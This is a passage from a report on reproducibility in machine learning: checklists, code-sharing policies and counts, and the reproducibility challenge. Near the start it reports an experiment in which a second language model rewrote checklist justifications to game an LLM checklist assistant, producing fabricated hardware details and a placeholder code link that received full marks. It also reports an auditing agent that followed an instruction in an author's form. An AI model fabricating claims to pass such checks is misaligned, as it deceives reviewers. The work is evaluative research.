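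Authors made 234 submissions to the assistant, covering 184 different papers. It marked every submission "needs improvement" on at least 8 of the 15 questions, and more than half on 12 or more. Because it was so strict, its verdicts don't show how many answers were wrong. Its designers had asked it for suggestions as well as a verdict, and a model asked how to improve something will usually suggest a change. Of the 52 authors who described problems with it, 20 said it was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict. It mistook one paper's thought experiment for a real one and asked for more detail about the setup. In another case, it took the word "interpretability" to mean that the research involved human subjects.

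Even so, about 70% of the 63 authors who answered surveys both before and after using it said they would revise their paper or checklist. In 40 cases authors sent the same paper in twice, so Goldberg and colleagues could compare the two forms:

- In 39 cases the authors rewrote at least one justification, and more than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length.
- In 22 cases they changed at least one answer. One of these forms had originally consisted entirely of placeholders, and on the others the authors changed between one and three answers.
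- Three authors changed "no" to "yes" on error bars, and five changed "N/A" to "yes" on documentation.

A longer justification may help a reviewer find information, but it doesn't make the experiment easier to repeat. When authors described what they would change, 14 mentioned better justifications and 6 mentioned adding details about experiments, data or computing. So the assistant seems mostly to have improved the checklist answers, with some benefit to the papers.

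Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether authors could fool the assistant without changing the paper. They had a second language model rewrite the justifications and revise them using the assistant's feedback, with up to three attempts per paper. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The assistant gave full marks to some fabricated justifications, including a description of hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper and a placeholder web address for the code.

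GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one would probably detect the missing hardware description. But the assistant could not open links, and no model can check whether an address leads to working code without doing that. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, went further by giving the authors' code as well as their answers to an AI agent, a language model that writes and runs code over many steps. For 36 papers at the STAI-X 2026 conference, authors filled in a form stating how to regenerate each table and figure, and the agent tried to follow it. One team had to acknowledge that several scripts listed as available on its form were missing.

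Authors' answers could also mislead the agent. The completed form for another paper included an instruction to assemble one table from saved results, and the agent followed it in all three runs with that form. In a run with a blank form, it went back to the code that generated the data and found a threshold different from the one in the paper.

### Whether careless answers matter

Defenders of checklists can reply that the accuracy of the answers doesn't matter. The NLP organisers introduced their checklist partly to remind authors what to include. If the Lisbon group reads the question about error bars two weeks before the deadline and trains its model four more times, the paper is better, even if someone then clicks through the form in thirty seconds. On this view, conferences don't need to collect the answers. According to Magnusson and colleagues, three computer vision conferences and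 IJCAI gave authors a checklist without collecting their responses.

Checklists can work as reminders only if authors see the questions in time to act on them. *ACL Ready* (Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a tool for drafting checklist answers, notes that authors often fill in the ACL form at the last moment. Evidence that the reminders work would have to come from the papers themselves, because a completed form can't show that the paper improved.

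Magnusson and colleagues roughly compared reporting before and after the checklist was introduced. Before it existed, other researchers had read 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018 and recorded whether each reported ten items that later appeared on the checklist. Accepted papers from 2020 and 2021 had higher reporting rates for eight of the ten, but these later rates came from authors' own answers. If about 13% of "yes" answers are wrong, as in Liu and Shah's sample, an item that authors claim to report in 60% of papers really appears in about 52%, so a modest rise could disappear. The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because the 2018 sample contained only experimental papers, to which more of the items would apply.

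Any gain seems to have come early. Apart from changes caused by the wording or by NAACL's blank option, no item's rate differed by more than 6.6 points between the four conferences, and the average difference was at most 2.2. Magnusson and colleagues read this as a sign that reporting had stagnated, but the data cover only about a year, which is a short time for habits to change.

The randomised ARRIVE trial by Hair and colleagues is a proper test of the reminder argument, and the form did not improve overall adherence. The trial covered 1,689 manuscripts on animal research submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2015. For a random half, staff told the authors to complete the ARRIVE checklist and give the page on which the manuscript covered each item. Nobody compared the forms with the manuscripts, so the trial measured roughly the effect of prompting alone. Trained assessors who didn't know which manuscripts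 were in which group then scored the 672 that the journal accepted.

The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant items in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other group, and no paper in either group met them all. Only one of the 38 items improved significantly. In the checklist group, 74.1% of papers described how the animals were kept, such as their food and light cycle, compared with 52.1% in the other group. Biologists already know these details and can add them in a sentence. Blinded assessment of outcomes, by contrast, has to be part of the experiment from the start, and the share of papers reporting it was nearly the same in both groups, at 19.2% with the checklist and 18.8% without. These results fit a modest version of the reminder argument, in which a checklist prompts authors to write down what they already know. Authors often left out such information even with the checklist,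 and fewer than 3% of papers in either group gave the required details of the animals' housing.

Hair and colleagues concluded that a checklist has little or no effect unless someone checks the answers. They cite the *Nature* journals, which made a checklist compulsory. Reporting at ten of those journals then improved significantly compared with other journals. The comparison wasn't randomised, so other changes at those journals may explain part of the gain.

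## Code release policies and how many papers share working code

A claim to have released code is among the easiest on a checklist to verify, because anybody can follow the link. NeurIPS introduced a separate code policy in 2019, which the programme chairs drafted and the conference's board approved before the May submission deadline.

### What NeurIPS asked for in 2019

The organisers called the policy an experiment and limited it to papers that proposed a new algorithm, or a change to an old one, and reported experiments with it. They exempted papers that only proved theorems about their algorithms. They also exempted papers that compared existing algorithms without proposing one, although such comparisons depend on code just as much.

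NeurIPS did not enforce the policy even for the papers it covered, and code for accepted papers was not due until the camera-ready deadline of 27 October, five months after submission. Reviewers had finished by then, so they could consider the code only if authors chose to share it earlier.

Authors could also submit a fresh reimplementation instead of the program that had produced the paper's numbers, since the organisers wanted the equivalent of an official implementation of the new method. The code didn't have to run for outsiders either, and could depend on confidential data, uncommon hardware such as a particular robot, or commercial software, provided the authors explained what was missing and why. The Lisbon group could therefore have complied by releasing a new program that had never produced the 94%. A policy like this helps people who want to build on a method more than people who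 want to check a result.

### The objections and how well the replies hold up

One of the objections Pineau and colleagues heard most often is that some authors work with data they can't release, such as hospital or bank records. The suggested remedy is to add a second set of experiments on a public benchmark. That is reasonable, but the objection is about data, and few papers without code could use this objection. Coakley and colleagues found that 27% of empirical papers in 2024 used public data but had no link to code, while only 4% had neither public data nor a link to code.

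Companies raised the issue of proprietary software. Pineau and colleagues reply that most industry papers had code by the camera-ready deadline, according to their authors, and that the policy had not stopped reviewers from accepting them. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) argue more forcefully in *Position* that either a paper has enough detail for competitors to rebuild the method, in which case withholding code only delays them a little, or it doesn't, in which case the paper has little scientific value. But a delay of a few months can be worth a lot to a company. Hicsonmez and colleagues accept a common compromise in which companies release the trained model and the code for running it but not the code for training it.

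A third objection is that some experiments need so many computers that no reviewer could rerun them. Pineau and colleagues point out that other teams reproduced both AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and BERT, a large language model from 2018, within months of their release. A conference reviewer with other papers to read could not have done the same. The better reply is that people can learn a good deal from code without running it, such as which settings the experiments used.

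The last objection is about the value of rerunning code. Anyone who reruns faulty code repeats its mistakes, as the Toronto group did with the leaked photographs. Pineau and colleagues agree that independent reimplementation is valuable. But they compare code to a mathematical proof, which is much easier to check than to find, though the comparison works only if somebody reads the code. They argue that the original program helps people who want to verify a method or rebuild it.

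Hicsonmez and colleagues add two excuses they have met in practice. One is that the developer has left, often an intern whose contract ended, and they answer that preparing the code should have been part of the job. The other is that the authors need time to polish the code. Hicsonmez and colleagues think this is mostly a way to delay the release, since AI coding assistants can now do most of the tidying. They concede that the slow part is making sure a stranger can install the program and reproduce the published numbers.

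### How authors and reviewers responded

NeurIPS 2018 merely allowed authors to attach code, and under 50% of accepted papers included it. In 2019, 74.4% of papers included code at the camera-ready stage.

| Conference | Policy | Papers with code at submission | Papers with code at camera-ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may attach code | No figure | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Organisers "highly encourage" code | 36% | 67% |
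| NeurIPS 2019 | Organisers expect code but don't require it | 40% | 74.4% |

Pineau and colleagues conclude that a voluntary policy was enough for the time being. The increase in code sharing is large, but ICML came close to the same level with encouragement alone, so the wording of the NeurIPS policy may have mattered less than a general change in habits. The rise from 40% to 74.4% within 2019 also compares two different groups, because the first figure covers all submissions and the second only accepted papers.

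Both NeurIPS 2019 figures come from authors' checklist answers. Reviewers partly checked the first, but nobody did the same for the 74.4%. Among submissions whose authors reported code, at least one reviewer confirmed it for 71.5%, or about 29% of all submissions. Some of the remaining authors may have counted a planned release, as some NLP authors did, and some reviewers may have missed the link.

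The organisers also surveyed reviewers, who reported 5,298 times that a submission came with code. They had looked at the code in 2,255 of those cases and found it useful in 1,315, about a quarter of the 5,298. In 3,881 other cases they wished they had been given code. Pineau and colleagues were pleasantly surprised by this interest, since nobody had asked reviewers to read code.

More recent evidence is less encouraging, though it comes from only a handful of papers. Hicsonmez and colleagues oversaw the reviewing of 74 submissions as area chairs at four recent computer vision conferences. Sixteen of the submissions included some code. Only two of the 48 reviews of those papers mentioned the code, and both just said that the reviewer appreciated the effort. Other reviewers may have looked at the code without saying so. But NeurIPS, ICLR and the two main vision conferences all tell reviewers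 that they don't have to read code, and unpaid reviewers with deadlines usually won't.

A few venues are stricter. VLDB, a database conference, requires authors to submit code. ICPR, a pattern recognition conference, offers a badge to accepted papers that pass a separate reproducibility review, which does not affect acceptance.

### Opening the repositories

Hicsonmez and colleagues measured how much code is available by trying to download it. They examined 55,377 papers from 2021 to 2025 at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) and the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV), which is held only in odd years.

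A script extracted the web addresses from each PDF, and a language model picked the one most likely to lead to the paper's own code. The script then tried to download the full repository, the online folder where authors keep their code. If the address led to a project page, the script searched that page for a repository. The language model then checked whether the files included training code, testing code and the trained weights, which are the numbers inside the finished model.

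Releasing test code without training code limits what others can check. If a group releases only a trained image classifier and a test script, other researchers can confirm the classifier's reported score on the test photographs, but they can't see whether some of those photographs were also in the training set.

Hicsonmez and colleagues adjusted their instructions to the language model until its answers matched a human reading of 100 papers. They say that the remaining errors were few and tended to overstate the amount of code. Dividing the counts in their appendix by the number of accepted papers gives these shares:

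| Conference | Training or test code, 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Training code, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 47.7% | 52.0% | 52.2% | 51.3% | 48.6% | 45.2% |
| ICML | 31.3% | 41.8% | 43.7% | 44.5% | 40.2% | 39.4% |
| NeurIPS | 38.4% | 46.3% | 50.9% | 49.3% | 47.1% | 36.4% |
| CVPR | 39.1% | 45.7% | 46.2% | 44.1% | 43.2% | 38.7% |
| ICCV | 42.1% | 47.9% | none held | 41.0% | 46.0% (2023) | 35.0% |

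The NeurIPS share for 2021 is only about half of the 74.4% that authors reported in 2019. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because some links from 2021 will have stopped working since, and authors can put code in a compressed file on the conference's website, where a search for web addresses would miss it. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many "yes" answers in 2019 referred to code that a later reader would struggle to get.

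### Decline or plateau

Hicsonmez and colleagues found that in 2025 the share of papers with any code fell by about seven percentage points at ICCV and by two points or less at CVPR, NeurIPS and ICLR, and rose slightly at ICML. These counts only partly support their report of a "marked decline" in code sharing at all five conferences. Elsewhere in the same paper they describe a plateau at 40–50%.

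In pooled figures for the five conferences, covering the years when all of them met, the share of papers with training or test code rose from 39.3% in 2021 to 46.5% in 2023, then levelled off at 46.8% in 2025. The number of accepted papers grew by 61% between 2023 and 2025, so the number of papers with code grew by about as much.

The share of papers with training code fell at every conference, and the pooled share went from 44.2% in 2023 to 39.0% in 2025. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the share of theory papers also shrank, so theory papers don't explain the decline. It may be happening because many researchers now prompt or evaluate a language model that somebody else trained, and so have no training code to share.

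Timing could also account for part of the fall. Authors often upload code after the conference, and those with the newest papers had the least time to do so before the count. Hicsonmez and colleagues collected citation counts in January 2026. If they cloned the repositories at about the same time, authors at ICCV 2025 (October) and NeurIPS 2025 (December) had had a few months at most, while those from 2023 had had over two years. Training code fell most at those two conferences, by about 11 points each, compared with less than 5 at the other three. At ICCV, 24% of the 1,455 repositories that the script cloned for 2025 had neither training nor test code, up from 14% for 2023.

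Some of those empty repositories will eventually contain code, but not all. Hicsonmez and colleagues say it is easy to find repositories that have been marked "code coming soon" for a year or more. Repeating the count on the same papers in 2027 would show how much of the decline was due to late releases.

At least one of the NeurIPS 2025 counts is probably wrong. Hicsonmez and colleagues report 1,927 papers with training code, 2,079 with test code and 2,608 with at least one of the two. That means only 54% of the papers with code had both kinds, compared with 85% at NeurIPS 2024 and 81% at ICLR and ICML in 2025. Authors at a single conference are unlikely to have changed their habits so suddenly. If the 2,608 is wrong and the share with both kinds was about the same as at ICLR, some 2,200 papers had code. The share of NeurIPS papers with code would then be about 42%, down nine points in a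 year, and the pooled share for the five conferences would be just under 45%.

The NeurIPS checklist may have distorted the script's results. The script found no web address in 684 NeurIPS papers in 2023, 2 in 2024 and 34 in 2025, presumably because papers now included the checklist, whose printed guidance contains web addresses. In 2025 the language model picked out a supposed code address in 5,066 of 5,290 papers, and 2,067 of those addresses could not be cloned, up from 858 the year before.

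If the model picks an address from the checklist and the clone fails, the paper is counted as having no code. That is correct for papers without code, but when a paper does have code, picking the wrong address makes the 2025 share too low. The checklist was also there in 2024, when far fewer clones failed, so it can't fully explain the jump in failures.

There is fairly firm evidence that code sharing stopped growing around 2023, and weaker evidence that training code has since become scarcer.

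### Why another count finds 69%

Coakley and colleagues, also writing in 2026, report that 69% of empirical papers in 2024 had open code. For the three conferences both studies cover (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), the figure that year is 49%, based on the repositories that Hicsonmez and colleagues opened.

Most of the difference comes from what counts as open code. Gundersen and Kjensmo surveyed papers by hand and checked that each link to code still worked. Coakley and colleagues built their method on that survey, but they used a language model that read only the text of each paper and so couldn't check links. They therefore counted a paper as having open code if it mentioned a link to code, even if the link was dead or the code was incomplete.

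The ICLR 2024 figures from Hicsonmez and colleagues show how much falls away after that point:

| ICLR 2024 | Papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 2,296 | 100% |
| With an address that looked like the paper's code | 1,945 | 85% |
| With a repository the script could clone | 1,464 | 64% |
| With training or test code inside | 1,199 | 52% |

Some of the 481 addresses that failed were not links to a paper's own code, because the model sometimes picked the address of a tool or other software that the paper only mentioned. But another 265 repositories opened and had no training or test code, and a count of links would include them.

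Two smaller factors widen the gap. Coakley and colleagues left out theory papers, which were 6% of the total in 2024, and this raises their percentage a little. Their language model also marked some papers as linking to code when they didn't. In a hand check of 160 papers, 89% of those the model marked as having open code did have it, and the model missed about 3% of the papers that had it. Correcting for both errors would lower 69% to about 63%, though a sample of 160 is too small to give an exact figure.

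A count can also be far too low. Paper2Code, which describes a system that writes programs from papers, found code links in just 20% of the 2024 papers from the same three conferences because it searched only the abstracts.

The two 2026 studies agree more closely on the trend than on the level. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of ICLR papers with a code link rose by about five percentage points a year up to 2021 and was flat from 2022 to 2024, which fits the plateau in the repositories.

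### Code that won't run, or isn't the code in the paper

Hicsonmez and colleagues opened repositories but did not run anything, so even their lower figures say nothing about whether the programs work. Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *Position*, which argues for more rigorous software engineering in machine learning, looked for signs that they would. They followed the links to GitHub, the most popular site for hosting code, in ICML papers from 2014 to 2024, and checked the top folder of each repository for files that careful programmers normally include. Among the 1,008 repositories from ICML 2024 they found the following:

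- **Instructions:** 95% had a README, the file that tells a newcomer what the program is and how to start it.
- **Licence:** about half had one. Without a licence, GitHub's terms let other people view the code and make a copy on the site, but do little else with it.
- **Dependencies:** 39.2% had one of the two standard files for listing them. The developers of PyTorch, a popular library for training models, don't guarantee the same results from one release to the next.
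- **Packaging:** about a quarter were set up so that others could install them automatically. A packaged project can list its dependencies in its installation file, so the true share with a usable list is higher than 39.2%, but it can't be much above two thirds.

Very few had automated tests, which are short programs that check whether the main one works as intended.

Their crawler checked the repositories in 2025, and some may have changed since the conference. It also followed every GitHub link in a paper, including links to other people's tools. Those tools are probably better maintained than the average research project, so these numbers may overstate the condition of the authors' own code.

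In 2020 NeurIPS published tips for releasing code, which asked authors to include a licence and a list of dependencies. In 2024 NeurIPS papers were no more likely than ICML or ICLR papers to include a list of dependencies, and they were the least likely of the three to include a licence. The tips seem to have had little effect, even though either file takes a minute to add and a single command can generate the list.

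Wolter and Veeramacheneni concede that it is harder to persuade researchers to write tests. Research groups race each other, a test that trains a neural network is slow and takes a lot of compute, and there is often no single correct output to compare against. They also worry that authors would withhold their code if reviewers demanded tests too rigidly. They suggest testing the data preparation code, which takes little compute to run and which authors write themselves, whereas the training step usually relies on large libraries that many people have already tested.

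A program that runs may still differ from what the paper describes. Hicsonmez and colleagues report from their own experience that published code sometimes lacks the extra steps that produced the best score, such as averaging the answers of several models. They also mention models released without training code, so nobody can tell what data they were trained on. They don't say how common these problems are, but users' complaints give some indication. Going by the counts for each conference, about 2% of the repositories with code had an open complaint about installation or reproducibility in 2023, and about 6% did in 2025 (the paper's text gives 4%). Nearly three quarters of the 2025 complaints concerned CVPR and ICCV papers. The number for these conferences rose sevenfold or more from one edition to the next, so part of the increase may come from a change in how the complaints were collected.

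Research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, has better evidence on mismatches between papers and their released code and data. *Reproducibility and Artifact Consistency of the SIGIR 2022 Recommender Systems Papers* (2025) examined papers with available code and data from a leading information retrieval conference. It found frequent inconsistencies between those files and the papers' descriptions of them, which left it unclear what the experiments had evaluated. Partly for this reason, the researchers could not confirm the claims in most of the papers.

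Even code that matches the paper may not be enough to check its main claim. Suppose a research group reports that its new method beats a baseline by two points, 94% to 92%, but releases only the new method's code. Other researchers can confirm the 94%, but if the group barely tuned the baseline, the release won't show it. Shehzad, Breuer and colleagues (2025) make this argument about recommender systems in *We share our code online*. Researchers in that field increasingly share their models' code, and the central claim of many papers is an improvement on existing models. They conclude that the new model's code alone is usually not enough to check such a claim.

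Papers on recommender systems often leave out the code for their baselines. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) identified 13 papers on recommenders that try to infer what a user currently wants. Only five had shared the files needed to reproduce the work, and none had shared the code that produced the baseline results. The usual counts of code sharing would still list those five as having "open code".

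*ACM TORS Raises the Bar* (2026), an editorial in *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems*, complains that authors often share their model but not the full pipeline behind the comparison. The journal has responded with a new reproducibility policy for such studies. Hicsonmez and colleagues would rather have reviewers check experiment logs and scores than rely on code at all.

### The index that closed

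For years, researchers could use Papers with Code, a free website owned by Meta, to find a paper's code or estimate roughly how many papers had any. The site linked papers to repositories and ranked methods by benchmark score. Its GitHub account also hosted the 2020 NeurIPS tips for releasing code.

Meta closed the Papers with Code site without notice on 24–25 July 2025, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code* (2026), a page on a website promoted as a replacement. Users first saw error messages, and within days the address redirected to a list of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. When it closed, the site had 79,817 links between papers and code and 9,327 benchmark leaderboards.

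Hugging Face began reviving Papers with Code at a new web address around May 2026. *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search* (Rogge, 2026) describes the site's purpose as helping people find the files that go with a paper and the best results in each area of AI.

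## The reproducibility challenge, from student projects to a NeurIPS track

Released code makes a paper easier to check, but researchers rarely gain much by spending weeks on another group's experiment. The reproducibility challenge was an attempt to give them more reason to do so. Most participants in the first round, at ICLR 2018, were graduate students working for course credit. The organisers have since offered journal publication, a separate conference for the challenge and, in 2026, a place on the NeurIPS programme.

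### How a round worked

Pineau and colleagues opened the NeurIPS 2019 round four days after the authors' deadline for releasing code, so that participants could use whatever had come out. Reviewing was over and the authors' names were public, so participants could also contact them. A team went through five steps:

1. It claimed one of the accepted papers.
2. It redid some or all of the experiments, either with the authors' code or with a program of its own written from the paper's description.
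3. It put questions to the authors through OpenReview, the website that hosted the round.
4. It posted a report there for anyone to read, in many cases with a link to its own code.
5. Reviewers from NeurIPS read the reports and picked a small number for *ReScience C*, a journal for reproductions of computational research.

The choice at the second step limits what a team can find out. A team that runs the authors' code learns fairly quickly whether it produces the published numbers but, like the Toronto group, will probably repeat any mistake in it. A team that writes its own program and gets lower numbers has to work out whether the fault is in the paper or in its own code, which is hard for students with a few weeks left in the term.

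Writing to the authors helps a team fill in missing details, but it makes the replication a weaker test of the paper. Suppose the Lisbon group tells a team that it halved the learning rate after the tenth pass through the photographs, and the team then gets 94%. A careful report records that the result now looks sound and that the paper left out a detail the next reader will need.

### Who took part

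Pineau and colleagues give these figures for the first three rounds:

| Round | Papers submitted to the conference | Papers claimed | Institutions taking part | Reports reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 | 981 | 123 | 31 | No figure |
| ICLR 2019 | 1,591 | 90 | 35 | 26 |
| NeurIPS 2019 | 6,743 (about 1,420 accepted) | 173 | 73 | 84 |

They report that claimed papers rose 92% in the last round. That is correct, but the baseline is ICLR 2019, which was a low point. Compared with 2018, the increase was 41%. The 173 claimed papers were about 12% of those NeurIPS accepted. Reviewers read 84 reports, so at most 6% of accepted papers had a reviewed report.

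The 73 institutions were 63 universities and 10 industrial laboratories. McGill, KTH in Sweden, Brown University and IIT Roorkee in India had the most participants. Participation was high there, and in several other places, because a professor had made the challenge a final course project. The University of Amsterdam later built a course, FACT AI, around it. The participation figures therefore partly measure how many teachers adopted the challenge, and are a weaker measure of how many established researchers wanted to check each other's work.

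### One report: does min-p sampling write better text?

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, by Rylan Schaeffer, Joshua Kazdan and Yegor Denisov-Blanch, won an Outstanding Paper Award in the 2026 round. They first released it in 2025 as an example of the work they wanted conferences to publish, alongside a proposal by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*.

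The paper under examination, by Nguyen and colleagues, was about how a language model picks its next word. The model gives every possible word a probability, and a rule called a sampler chooses among them. A sampler that draws words in proportion to their probabilities will occasionally pick an absurd one. Min-p sampling avoids this by discarding every word whose probability is below a fixed fraction of the most likely word's. If the fraction is 0.1 and the most likely word has a probability of 40%, every word below 4% is discarded. If the model is unsure and its most likely word has only 5%, the cutoff drops to 0.5%. Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p produced better and more varied text than older samplers, and ICLR 2025 chose the paper as one of the few to be presented in a talk.

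Schaeffer's team went back over the evidence in the paper and ran more experiments with the authors' own code. There were four kinds of evidence:

- **Human ratings:** the team reported that the original analysis had left out some of the data and used statistical tests incorrectly. In its own analysis min-p did no better than the older samplers on quality, variety or the trade-off between them. Nguyen and colleagues responded with a new human study, and Schaeffer's team read that one the same way.
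- **Benchmarks:** the team tried many more settings for every sampler and compared samplers that had had equal numbers of tries, so that extra tuning favoured none of them. On those terms min-p had no advantage.
- **Ratings by a language model:** the team found the method unclear and the reporting inconsistent.
- **Popularity:** the original paper said that some 49,000 GitHub repositories used min-p. Its authors removed the figure after the team questioned it.

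The code was public, and outsiders could run and extend it. Min-p works as a sampler, but the paper's main claim, that it is better than the alternatives, did not hold up.

### Why the organisers give no score

The min-p paper was reproducible in the sense that its code ran, but its main conclusion didn't hold up, so answering either "yes" or "no" would mislead somebody. Pineau and colleagues declined to give scores for this sort of reason. They write that a study rarely ends in a simple yes or no, and that most of the reports describe how closely a team could match the methods, the results and the claims, each to a different degree. NeurIPS repeated the point when it announced the 2026 track, calling reproducibility "not a binary outcome".

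This is reasonable for a single paper. Suppose a team repeats the Lisbon paper's experiments and finds that the new method beats the baseline by one point instead of two, that, as the paper claimed, the advantage grows with more photographs, and that it disappears on insects. A reader choosing a method for birds needs all three findings.

The challenge reports can't be used to calculate a reproducibility rate. Teams tested different numbers of claims and had different standards for a close enough match, so their successes can't be meaningfully added up. Participants also chose their own papers. Students with one ordinary computer presumably chose experiments that needed little compute and already had code available, which would make the literature look more reproducible than it is. Others may have picked a result because they doubted it, which would have the opposite effect.

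Unfinished attempts add to the uncertainty about how many papers could be reproduced. For NeurIPS 2019, 173 papers were claimed and 84 reports were reviewed. Suppose that 60 of those reports had confirmed their papers, a rate of 71%. The rate among all claimed papers would be 35% if the missing attempts all failed and 86% if they all succeeded. Students are probably more likely to give up when they can't get an experiment to work, so the true rate would tend towards the lower end. These figures also exclude the roughly 1,250 accepted papers that nobody claimed.

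Scoring individual claims instead of whole papers is one way to count results without losing the nuance. *Reproducing ICML 2026* (ICML 2026 Agent Repro, 2026) did this when it invited people to check that year's ICML papers with coding agents. Measuring a reproducibility rate also requires a fixed rule for success and a defined set of papers, and the researchers who have published such rates designed separate studies to do so.

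### Better rewards

The organisers explain that machine learning researchers win recognition for novelty, and a person who redoes an experiment has no new architecture, record score or dataset to show for it. Pineau and colleagues had wondered whether cash or badges would help, but the organisers have relied mostly on publication and prestige as incentives.

At first, *ReScience C* published the few reports that reviewers selected. In 2022 and 2023 some participants could also present posters at NeurIPS, through its track for journal papers. From 2023 the organisers moved publication to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal better known in the field. TMLR suits reproducibility reports because its reviewers ask whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested, but don't otherwise require novelty. It also marks such papers with a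 "reproducibility certification".

The eighth edition was the first with its own in-person conference, a one-day meeting at Princeton University on 21 August 2025. Participants needed a TMLR decision by 20 June to present there. According to MLRC's agenda, Soumith Chintala, who founded the PyTorch library, gave a keynote called "Reproducibility Is a Heroic Act: Not Efficient, Not Legal, Not Credited".

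It is hard to tell whether the better rewards brought in more or better work, because the early figures count papers that someone planned to reproduce, while the later ones count papers that passed journal review. The public record also has gaps. The challenge's website still links to Papers with Code for the 2020, 2021 and 2022 editions, but those links have not led to the original site since Meta closed it. The challenge does have OpenReview pages for those years.

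The move to TMLR also changed who can realistically take part. A student can finish a course report in a term, and in 2019 anyone could read it even if reviewers didn't select it. A TMLR paper has to get through months of review and revision. The organisers now say that they welcome confirmations and failures equally, but that the most insightful submissions test a paper's claims in new settings and add something of their own. Such studies are more interesting to read, but this preference makes plain confirmations less attractive to write, and many of those would be needed to learn how reliable the literature is.

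### The 2026 track

For 2026, a reproducibility paper first had to be accepted by TMLR, outright or with minor revisions, by 30 September. Its authors could then put it forward, or a TMLR editor could nominate it. A committee from the challenge carried out what NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes as a light compatibility review, mostly to check that the paper fitted the track. The call strongly recommends sharing code and suggests storing it in the Software Heritage Archive, which gives each version a permanent identifier, but requires neither.

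The committee accepted 16 papers. The authors are due to present them in Sydney on 10 December, with talks during the day and posters in the evening. NeurIPS (2026) chose 88 papers for its separate journal track, 64 of them from TMLR. TMLR (2026) also certified a reproducibility study that is not among the 16, by Terver, LeCun and others, on what makes a type of planning model succeed.

Going by their titles, 13 of the 16 papers re-examine a single earlier piece of work. Two teams chose the same paper on bilinear MLPs, a kind of network layer that is easier to interpret, and another two chose FACTER, a method for making a language model's recommendations fairer. The 13 papers therefore cover 11 originals, compared with the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025 alone. The duplicates let readers compare what two teams found in the same paper. The Best Paper Award went to one of the other three, an audit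 that used AI agents to examine many NeurIPS 2025 papers.

### The case for a refutations track

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that conferences need more than a place to publish reproductions, because they have no proper way to correct the record. A journal's editors can retract a paper or attach a correction, but conference organisers can't make authors withdraw an accepted paper. Critics therefore post on blogs or social media, where no independent expert checks what they write and the most vocal person can win the argument.

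One example on their list is *Privacy for Free*, which won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML 2022. A model can leak information about the people in its training data, for instance by letting an outsider work out whether a particular patient's record was included. The prize paper claimed that data condensation, which squeezes a large dataset into a small synthetic one, lets researchers train models that are both accurate and private. Nicholas Carlini, Vitaly Feldman and Milad Nasr replied that:

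- statistical tests showed no gain in privacy over a naive baseline;
- a standard method from 2016 did better;
- one assumption in the paper's proof was stronger than the result it was meant to prove, so the theorem gave no support.

Checking the first two points requires experiments, but anyone can check the third by hand. Rerunning the prize paper's code would not have revealed the third problem, which is why Schaeffer and colleagues prefer "refutations and critiques" to "reproducibility". Their proposal also covers papers whose results can be reproduced but whose conclusions rest on an unrealistic assumption. For instance, several papers predicted that language models would collapse if trained on the output of earlier models. Critics pointed out that those experiments discarded all the original data at every step, and found little or no decline when the data was kept.

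They propose judging submissions on rigour, on whether the criticism touches a central claim, on the criticised paper's influence and on whether the critique is constructive. The conference would link each critique to the original paper and give that paper's authors a formal part in the review. Their model is the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track, set up because the main track gave people too little reason to publish such work.

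Schaeffer and colleagues answer three objections. One is that good refutations already get into the main track and sometimes win awards, as a 2021 paper questioning years of progress in reinforcement learning did. They reply that critics have a harder time, because reviewers are often indifferent to the criticised paper and occasionally have ties to it. Their evidence is thin. They cite the experience of one researcher, Andreas Kirsch, who sent a critique to TMLR and still had to push back hard against indifferent reviewers, and they admit relying partly on anecdotes because little research exists.

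Another objection is that the track would attract nitpicking and feuds. The track's proponents think strict criteria and a right of reply would prevent this. That may work for a few dozen submissions, but they also complain that NeurIPS, which received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, doesn't have enough qualified reviewers, and the new track would need some of the same people.

The last is that refutations can be wrong too. They give an example themselves. Critics first reported that Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence against manipulated images, was not robust, but later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. The proposed remedy is several rounds of exchange with the original authors, which would catch some mistakes but slow the process down.

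Some of the proposal's 15 authors have a stake in the list. Schaeffer wrote several of the critiques on it, and Francesco Orabona wrote the one against an ICML 2023 prize paper. Two others, Koustuv Sinha and Jessica Zosa Forde, were chairs of the Princeton conference.

### How far the track meets the demand

Within a year and a half of the proposal, NeurIPS had a track that accepted the critique of min-p, the proposal's own example, and gave it a prize. The track is therefore open to at least some refutations in the broad sense. It also gives critics the visibility of a large conference, which Schaeffer and colleagues wanted most, and independent review before anyone presents.

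The resemblance is weaker in other respects. NeurIPS calls the track an experiment. The track's papers belong to TMLR's proceedings, not those of NeurIPS, and their authors present only in Sydney, while journal-track authors also present in Atlanta and Paris. The call includes no role for the original paper's authors and no commitment to attach a critique to the paper it criticises, so a reader who finds a flawed NeurIPS paper online may still see no sign that anyone has challenged it.

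The call also requires reproducibility to be a submission's "central focus", which would probably exclude a critique that only exposes a bad assumption in a proof. It limits the track to studies of work published since 2025, which, read strictly, would exclude a critique of the ICML 2022 prize paper. The committee seems to have applied that limit loosely, since one accepted paper re-examines XFeat, an image-matching method from CVPR 2024.

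## Replication studies that counted how many results held up

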